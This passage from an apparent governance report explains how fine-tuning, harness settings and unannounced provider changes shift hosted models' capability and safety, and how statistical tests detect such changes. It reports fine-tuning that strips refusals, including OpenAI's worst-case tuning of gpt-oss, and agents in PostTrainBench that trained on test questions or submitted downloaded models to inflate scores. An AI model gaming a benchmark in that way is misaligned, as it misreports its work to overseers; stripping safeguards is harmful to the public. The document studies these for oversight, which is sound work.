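If the model gave an answer a probability of one in eight when it first saw that answer in training and one in two at the end, it absorbed 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Bringing out a skill should take few bits in total, since the weights already hold most of what the model needs. The paper uses toy models to illustrate the distinction between bringing out a skill and teaching a new one. An approver would need the training data and a record of the whole training run to compute the number of bits.

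A more practical check is to give the old version more attempts. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 open base models, which had only their initial training, with the versions their developers had refined afterwards. Each model tried each task 128 times on three benchmarks of tool use. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

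pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeds in 10 of 128 attempts has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding on a single try but a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 32 tries. If fine-tuning then made it succeed every time, an examiner who had tried the task once before fine-tuning would probably conclude that the model had gained a new skill, while one who had tried it 32 times would see that an existing skill had become more reliable.

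The refined models usually did better on a single try, but the base models often solved more tasks when given many tries. On a simulated shopping site, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B failed 12.4 per cent of tasks in all 128 attempts, compared with 44 per cent for the refined version. A refined model that always fails a task may therefore come from a base model that could sometimes do it, and later fine-tuning might restore the skill, although Oh and colleagues did not test that. They also switched off the refined models' step-by-step reasoning mode, so the results may understate what those models could do.

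Approving a base model does not automatically cover these effects, because the evidence comes from a model that the organisation no longer runs. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, points out that testing the released base model will not reveal safety drift in the deployed one. An organisation also cannot decide whether to re-test from the name of the technique alone. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies 48 ways to modify a trained model, but treats re-certification as a separate decision that depends on the model's purpose, its risks and the applicable rules.

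### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models on school maths problems or database queries, neither of which was meant to teach anything harmful. They then gave the models malicious instructions and used an automated classifier to count how often the models failed to refuse.

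| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 20 passes through the maths data | After 20 passes through the database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

Twenty passes is a lot of training, but after five passes the Llama model already complied with 7.6 per cent of the instructions in the maths case and 28.5 per cent in the database case. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own defence against this effect, so they had a reason to choose settings that showed it clearly. Still, a reviewer reading an inventory that correctly listed "school maths problems" as the training data would have no reason to suspect the change.

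Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and they tested how repeatable the measurements were. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets with safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. These runs and a further experiment produced 150 versions, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests.

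Fine-tuning made models comply with more harmful requests in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, versions of the Llama model fine-tuned with the same data and settings complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of requests, depending on the random seed. If an organisation had set its limit at 78 per cent, whether the model passed could have depended on the seed. Even repeated tests of one fine-tuned version gave different scores, because the model's outputs were partly random.

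In the further experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the training questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. This damaged its refusals far less than training on answers written by people. They concluded that the damage came mostly from the new content or format of the answers and little from the mechanics of training. The agency may therefore have more reason to be suspicious of a batch of letters in an unfamiliar format than of another run on familiar ones.

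### When the safety test misreads the model

Several of the same researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, then varied the test as well as the training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the researchers could see whether each model had learned its task. They asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used two automated judges to check the responses, one for harmful content and one for compliance with the request.

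The results depended on the questions and the judge used. Measured by harmful content, safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. In the earlier study, by contrast, harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising. The two studies used different training tasks and tests, so neither supports a general rule for how much training is safe.

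Some of the apparent harm was an error by the judge. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter began to answer unsafe questions the same way. The judge often labelled these answers unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a model's harm score tended to rise as its answers became less coherent. A reviewer who looked only at the score could reject an adapter as dangerous when its answers had only become useless. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably reveal the mistake.

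These studies measure safeguards rather than skill. If fine-tuning made a model much better at finding software flaws but left its refusals intact, its refusal score would stay the same. A skill test made up of requests that the model refuses would also miss the gain, because the model would score zero however skilled it was.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models whose weights it could not withdraw once people had downloaded them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that assessing such a release should include testing the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its own versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It did not release these versions.

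In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero in the modified model, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

The modified model scored substantially higher than the released one on many biology tests. It had become more skilled, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing rather than from newly taught knowledge. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

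In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals. Most failures came from managing time poorly, making mistakes with tools and giving up too early, and fine-tuning did not fix these habits. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

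Wallace and colleagues compared the modified versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of risk. In OpenAI's own tests, the modified versions beat o3 on one biology benchmark, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. On four outside biology tests, they were about equal to o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company released it.

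This is stronger evidence than a test of the base model alone because it covers some later changes in advance. If OpenAI's best methods and a large budget could not bring the model to High, a contractor retraining it on letters from the public almost certainly won't either. The argument weakens as methods and tools improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so others might get more out of the model. They also acknowledge that comparing each new model with those already available can miss small gains that add up, as Anthropic's choice of baseline can. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model.

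### How much capability a small budget buys

The gpt-oss study assumed a well-funded attacker. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training could improve a model's capabilities on a small budget. It gave AI agents ten hours on one H100, a common AI chip, costing up to about $30. Each agent had to improve one of four small base models on one of seven benchmarks, choosing its own training method and data. The table gives averages over the four models for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall.

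| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned by the best agent | Developers' own refined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School maths | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Function calling means writing a correct request to another program, which a model must do to use tools. Scores on this skill rose from almost nothing to 75.9 per cent in ten hours. Another agent trained one of the models to score 89 per cent, while Google's own refined version scored 67 per cent. On school maths, by contrast, a better prompt raised scores slightly more than training did, so much of the apparent gain from training probably came from bringing out what the models already knew.

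These figures allow a rough estimate of the gain per unit of compute. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two models that their makers produced by further training, publishes its compute under the EU's hardware-based method:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the chip's maximum speed and U the fraction of that speed used. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. One chip running at full speed for ten hours would perform 3.6 × 10^19 operations, about as many as the contractor's adapter needed and far below the EU's one-third threshold. Function calling improved by at least 20 percentage points for every 10^19 operations, while competition maths improved by about one. A reviewer who knew only the compute could not tell these cases apart.

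*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) suggested measuring such gains as "compute-equivalent gain", or how many times more training compute would have produced the same result. If a fine-tuned model matches one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is five. This would put fine-tuning on the same scale as the training-compute thresholds in official rules. But the estimates were rough, because they used data from only one earlier study for each technique. The gain may also differ between benchmarks and model sizes.

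The same kind of budget also produces larger gains as the agents that do the training improve. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised a small base model's average on PostTrainBench from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent, against 44.8 per cent for the developer's refined version. It closed about four-fifths of the gap, while the best agent in March closed just over a third, although the March figure averages four models. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and changed only its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The average score of the models the agent trained rose from 35.7 to 42.3 per cent.

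Fine-tuning often fails, too. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents 24 hours to improve models that handle images, audio and video. Of the 48 average results, 25 were worse than the original model, and the largest average gain across the tasks was 0.73 percentage points. Skills the agents were not trying to improve also changed. In one set of runs, based on software repair with images, all six set-ups raised scores on a test of image understanding and lowered them on a test of audio reasoning. A reviewer who tested only the skill the contractor meant to improve would miss such changes.

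Some gains in PostTrainBench were not genuine, because agents occasionally trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Rank and colleagues used another model to look for cheating and gave the runs where it found any the base model's score. An approver can guard against cheating by keeping the test questions away from whoever does the training.

### Who can see the change

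An organisation can test for these effects only if it has the right materials. What it has depends on who did the fine-tuning.

| Who fine-tuned the model | What the organisation has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation or its contractor | The base model, the adapter, the training data and the settings | Expertise and time to run the tests |
| A publisher that shares a modified model | The finished weights and usually the name of the base model | The training data, the method and any safety results |
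| The provider of a hosted model, as a service | Its own training data and the model's outputs | The weights and most details of the training |

The agency is in the best position with its adapter, provided the contract entitles it to the training data and settings. It can run the January and June versions on the same requests and repeat the training with another seed to see how much of any difference is due to chance. If the contractor delivers only the finished adapter, the agency has little more to work with than someone who downloads a stranger's model.

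When fine-tuning is sold as a service, the provider holds most of the evidence. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a service in which the customer uploads its data, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer never receives the weights. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on GPT-4o-mini through such a service, but they had too little control over the training to compare the results directly with those for the open models.

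The provider has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it could run the same tests on both versions for every customer's job. It could also check the training data for dangerous material. But it may not know what the customer will use the model for or which tools the customer will connect. The customer knows these things but can test only the model's outputs, and a small fine-tuning step is hard to detect from outputs alone. The customer should therefore ask for the provider's test results when ordering the training.

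### What publishers document

An organisation that downloads a modified model depends on its model card. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, checked what these cards contain. They used a count from January 2026 to choose four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face, then collected 2,688 models derived from them. They kept the 1,298 cards that matched keywords about fine-tuning and safety, and had a language model check whether each card documented the task, method, training data and anything related to safety.

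Only 147 cards, or 5.5 per cent of the derivatives, documented safety. The training data was documented on 362 cards, or 13.5 per cent, and 65 cards covered all four subjects. Derivatives of larger models documented safety somewhat more often, with 324 of 3,353 (9.7 per cent) doing so for an 8-billion-parameter model and 12 of 132 (9.1 per cent) for a 27-billion-parameter model.

Even these figures probably overstate safety testing, because a card counted as documenting safety if it announced that the publisher had removed the model's refusals. That is useful to know, but it is not a safety test. The language model that read the cards was small and may have made mistakes in either direction. The keyword filter could also have dropped some relevant cards, though a card with no words about safety is unlikely to report a safety evaluation.

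Han and Takahashi also tested some of the derivatives, and the model cards were a poor guide to the results. A Llama model trained to assess cyber threats scored 16.2 points safer on cyber misuse than the official version it was compared with. A Qwen model trained for competitive programming, whose card had no safety note, scored 15.8 points less safe. A cautious reviewer who used only the cards to choose which model to test might well have chosen the wrong one. The four Qwen derivatives also lost an average of 9.2 points in tests of knowledge and reasoning.

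### Gains on unchanged weights

A model can also become more capable without any training. Oh and colleagues kept the weights of eight base models fixed and gave them a light harness, with a simple prompt and more tolerant handling of tool requests. Their average success rate on a function-calling benchmark rose from 5.6 to 15.6 per cent on a single try, and from 15.2 to 49.1 per cent over 32 tries. The harness made almost no difference on another benchmark, and it made the refined models worse, so a reviewer cannot assume that a harness affects every model in the same way.

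A much larger gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes changing how GPT-5.6 Sol kept track of a game. One setting preserved the model's reasoning between requests, and the other turned on compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue working. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

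On the day of its release, 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

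The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because a rival might also do better with a harness designed for it. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. But an approver who wants to know the most Astra can do should use the higher score. If the examiners had tested only with the standard harness, they would have underestimated the model by 37 points on the day it came out.

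Astra's name, version and weight hash would be the same for both scores. The difference in scores would not trigger rules based on training compute either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on inference, the computing a model does when it answers a request. However, the EU's voluntary code does cover extra computing during use.

The agency could face the same kind of change if its vendor turned on retained reasoning for the hosted model that drafts replies, which might take one or two lines in a configuration file. CISA's rules leave it optional to list that file in the SBOM with its own hash. If the agency had asked the vendor to do so, the next comparison would show the change, and a reviewer could retest the assistant with the new settings. If the provider changed the default on its own servers instead, the file would stay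 the same and the comparison would not show the change.

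## Hosted models that change under the same name

Retained reasoning is one of the settings that a provider can change on its servers without changing the model's name. There are at least seven layers between the model name in the agency's software and the draft reply. The table shows which of these layers Anthropic commits to keeping fixed in a pinned version.

| Layer | What it does | Fixed in a pinned version? |
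|---|---|---|
| Routing | Chooses the servers, and sometimes the model, that handle a request | No |
| Weights | Determine how probable each possible next token is | Yes |
| Numerical precision and sampling | Set how exactly the chips calculate those probabilities, and how the software picks a token | No |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before it reads the request | No, but API customers normally write their own |
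| Reasoning effort | Sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers | No, but API customers can set it |
| Filters | Block a request or pass it to another model | No |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or send messages | No, but API customers choose which to connect |

A customer's control over these changes depends on how it buys the model. A developer who uses the provider's programming interface (API) can pin the weights and write the system prompt. Someone who uses a finished product, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, gets whatever prompt and default settings the provider has chosen at the time. The agency has less control than either, because its vendor and the vendor's provider can both make changes.

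### Notice periods and retirement

A pinned version works only while the provider keeps the model running. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail. Make, an automation company, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that every request to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would return an error after the models were retired on that date.

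OpenAI also stops accepting requests for a retired model through its standard API, and it emails affected customers beforehand. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party guide, customers get at least three months' notice for specialised variants such as the Codex programming models, but as little as two weeks for previews, and less if safety or compliance requires it. Model names can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest as a "model snapshot", although most people would take a name ending in "-latest" for an alias.

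Requests to retired models on Google Cloud typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. Google also offers models directly to developers through the Gemini API. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown there as turning the model off completely, so that the endpoint is no longer available. But Google has often kept the old name working on the API and sent requests to a newer model. For example, in February 2026 it announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March, and on that day it pointed the name at gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

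Even when a model's name includes a date, the provider can redirect that name to a different version. On 6 May 2025 Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and pointed the older name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 at it. Customers who had chosen the March name to avoid changes were using the May model from then on.

An error is better for an approver than a redirect. An error stops work on the letters for a day, but somebody then has to choose a replacement and ask whether the approval covers it. After a redirect, a different model answers the letters under the old model's approval.

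The agency also needs to know which platform its vendor uses, because a model's retirement date may differ between platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that the Gemini API documentation listed no shutdown date for that model, while Google Cloud's documentation listed 20 October 2026. Anthropic also tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them.

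### The Gemini 2.5 redirect of December 2026

In June 2026 Google listed 16 October as the earliest possible retirement date for gemini-2.5-pro. On 18 September it limited the 2.5 models to customers already using them, but said the models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice.

Google gave further notice 45 days later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, has an entry for 2 November announcing the deprecation of gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash. From 1 December, Google would route requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash and requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite, which gave customers 29 days to test the replacements. An entry for 1 December lists the change as effective that day.

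The report comes from an aggregator, which is weaker evidence than Google's own page, but it is very probably right because Google recorded two similar redirects in its release notes on 8 October. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which Google had released 56 days earlier, began going to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash began going to gemini-3.6-flash. Google announced both redirects on the day they took effect.

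None of these updates was strictly silent, since the release notes listed them. But the agency's inventory would have shown the same name and an "unknown" hash before and after. Some customers will have noticed because their software broke. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not accept several settings that the 2.5 models did, including those that control how randomly the model picks its words.

### Documented incidents

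Most of what outsiders know about unannounced changes comes from providers' accounts of what went wrong. In the cases below, the provider attributed the problem to something other than new weights.

| Product | Layer that changed | How long it lasted | Who noticed first | When the provider explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Routing | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | Users | By 9 September, in full on 17 September |
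| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Sampling | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Users | In full on 17 September |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 | Precision and sampling | Late August to 4 September 2025, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Users | By 9 September, in full on 17 September |
| Claude Code | Reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users | At the time, in the product |
| Claude Code | Retained reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Users | 23 April |
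| Claude Code | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 23 April |
| Grok on X | System prompt | Less than a day, 14 May 2025 | Users | 15 May |
| Grok on X | Instructions added to the prompt | About 16 hours, 7 to 8 July 2025 | Users | 12 July |

The routing error at first sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). If the agency had sent ten separate test letters that week, there was a 92 per cent chance that none would have gone to the wrong servers (0.992 to the tenth power). On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message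 misrouted. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same servers, so some users kept getting worse answers while others saw nothing wrong.

Another bug made the model produce out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third bug was much harder to find. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. The steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had been working around part of this problem since December 2024. In late August it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. This exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut failed only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same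 prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's own tests missed these problems. The company said that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its benchmark scores held up, and that privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers waited about five weeks for an explanation of the routing error. Willison (2025) quoted the company's notice in *Anthropic status* on 9 September, and the full account followed on 17 September. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

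### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next episode involved the product built around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected, so a developer who called the same models directly would have seen no decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster. The company explained the change in an in-product message, and most users kept the new default even after it added further notices on how to raise the setting. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after complaints.

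The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug had gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

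The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes six weeks of complaints before Anthropic fully explained the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The users were right that something was wrong, but nobody outside the company could have worked out the cause, because three changes had reached different users at different times.

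The two Grok incidents were far easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot on the social network X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July the bot posted antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler, which xAI traced to outdated instructions that an update had restored. The posts were public, so people noticed within hours. Nobody outside the agency sees its draft replies, so a similar edit to the vendor's prompt might last until a caseworker happened to object.

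### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

People have suspected that hosted models quietly get worse since at least 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. A revised version of the paper reported that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent.

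OpenAI had released the two versions openly, under different dated names, and customers could choose between them, so the results did not prove a secret decline, as many readers thought. They were also weaker evidence about skill than they seemed. The June model often wrapped its programs in formatting marks that the researchers' test did not strip out, so working code counted as a failure. The first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. Critics showed that the March model had mostly answered "prime" and the June model mostly "composite", with little sign that either could do the calculation.

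The comparison does support a narrower point for approvers. When OpenAI switched the undated name "gpt-4" from one version to the other, customers using that name were switched too, and software that expected bare code could stop working that day.

### The class action over Claude's service

In August 2026 a subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports his claim that the company kept charging full subscription fees while giving customers less than they had paid for. The complaint cites the problems with Claude Code that Anthropic had acknowledged, and a change on 26 March that used up customers' allowances faster at busy times. Anthropic had reset the allowances and raised them in May.

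When the case was reported, these were still allegations in a proposed class action, and the court had not yet decided whether Pascual could represent other subscribers. The case is easy to confuse with *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), which is about whether Anthropic misled people about how much use its Max plans allow, not about changes to the model.

Pascual's case relies on Anthropic's own account of its mistakes. If he wins, subscribers may get some money back, but other providers may publish less about their mistakes.

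### Gains that nobody reports

Every incident in the table above made a product worse or made it misbehave. No provider appears to have published a comparable account of a hosted model becoming more capable without an announcement. Such gains may be rare, but they would also be much harder to notice.

Suppose the agency's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a day, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1 to 3 per cent. Caseworkers would have 20 more bad drafts to correct each day, and someone would complain within a week. If an update doubled the model's skill at writing attack software, the replies would not show it. Even a harmless improvement can go unnoticed, because a caseworker who found in January that the assistant could not read tables has probably stopped giving it tables. Customers who do notice an improvement cannot get a refund by reporting it, and a customer who obtains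 working attack code has good reason not to tell anyone.

Providers also test mainly for declines in performance. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence, and a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt. Those tests would record gains as well as losses, but someone would have to check the results for gains.

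Some announced changes under an unchanged name are improvements. Google described the model it put behind the March 2025 name as better at code and function calling. With Opus 4.7, Claude Code users who had never chosen an effort level moved automatically to a setting above "high", according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. On 1 December 2026, Google gave two weeks' notice that requests for gemini-4-argon would go to gemini-4-carbon. The newer model can spend more tokens reasoning about complex tasks, according to Releasebot.

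A repair can have the same effect. Someone who tested Claude Code on 1 April 2026 tested it at medium effort. A week later the default was high again, so staff had a stronger product than the one approved, and nobody had reason to complain. An approver who tests during a bad month will underestimate the model and may never learn that the month was bad. Monitoring the outputs for any change, good or bad, would at least not depend on complaints.

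### Why providers change models quickly

Providers should not have to freeze everything. If someone finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the provider should change the filter the same day. Announcing the change in advance would tell attackers what to try. Anthropic's rollbacks in September 2025 were also changes under existing names, and customers would not have wanted to wait 60 days for them. The repair altered sampling slightly, and Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

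Other reasons have more to do with cost. Old models occupy chips that newer ones could use, which is roughly the reason Google gave in September 2026 for restricting access to Gemini 2.5. Lower reasoning effort makes answers faster and cheaper. These aims are legitimate, but they are seldom too urgent for providers to notify customers before making the change.

A workable contract would let the provider make security changes to any layer immediately, but require it to tell the agency within a day which layer had changed, without details that would help an attacker. The provider would have to give notice of other changes in advance. Notice would help even when the provider doesn't know it has made a mistake. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic didn't know that its new code contained a bug, but it knew it had changed how Claude Code stored the model's reasoning. A one-line notice that day would have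 given users who found the assistant forgetful an obvious possible cause to check.

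## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

A customer who isn't told about a change can still look for one in the model's answers. Suppose the agency saved the hosted model's answers to a set of prompts in January and sends the same prompts again in June. Some answers will differ even if the provider has changed nothing, because the software picks each token partly at random. The agency therefore has to test whether the January and June answers come from the same probability distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample test.

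The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5 or 1 per cent. This is how often the test will report a change when there is none. The test's power is how often it detects a real change. High power is hard to achieve with text because so many answers are possible. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so two batches of 50-token answers from the same model may have no answers in common. A useful test therefore has to measure partial similarity between answers.

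### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up two answers to the same prompt and calculate the share of positions at which they have the same token. They average this agreement over many pairs and combine the averages:

distance = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2 × A(old, new)

Here A(old, old) is the average agreement between two January answers, A(new, new) between two June answers, and A(old, new) between one of each. If the model is the same, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. This measure belongs to a family called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

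In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models with quantized weights or a hidden statistical watermark. It also detected full fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. The prompts were snippets from Wikipedia, but the test still detected fine-tuning on computer code, because fine-tuning all the weights also shifts a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

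Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared the answers with those from Meta's published weights at two levels of precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that none of the nine saw the results before publication.

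The agency can use its own January answers as the reference, so this test also works without access to the model's weights. The test can also compare things other than wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to a model's choice of tools. If in January the model answered an ambiguous request by searching the web 70 per cent of the time and querying a database 30 per cent of the time, and in June the split was even, the squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A change in tool choice may matter more to the agency than a change in phrasing once staff have connected the assistant to the case database.

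### The rank-based uniformity test

If the weights are public, the tester can run the genuine model and generate as many reference answers as the test needs. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request one answer per prompt from the endpoint and generate 100 with their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how far down its tokens tend to appear in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens, then rank the endpoint's answer among the 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. Over 100 prompts, a genuine endpoint's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the endpoint is probably running something else.

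The test is cheap because it sends only one request per prompt, and it can use ordinary questions from real users. It was usually more powerful than MMD with the same number of requests. It detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. It also detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 training examples. Neither method reliably detected the change in two of the three models when their weights were reduced to eight bits.

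A test can be too sensitive to small formatting differences. In the study, MMD flagged Hugging Face's live endpoint for a Mistral model in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, so the answers no longer lined up. When they restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in only 21 per cent of trials.

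The agency could use the rank test if its vendor rented an open-weight model from a hosting company. It cannot use it on a closed model, because only the provider has a genuine copy to run.

### Log-probability tracking

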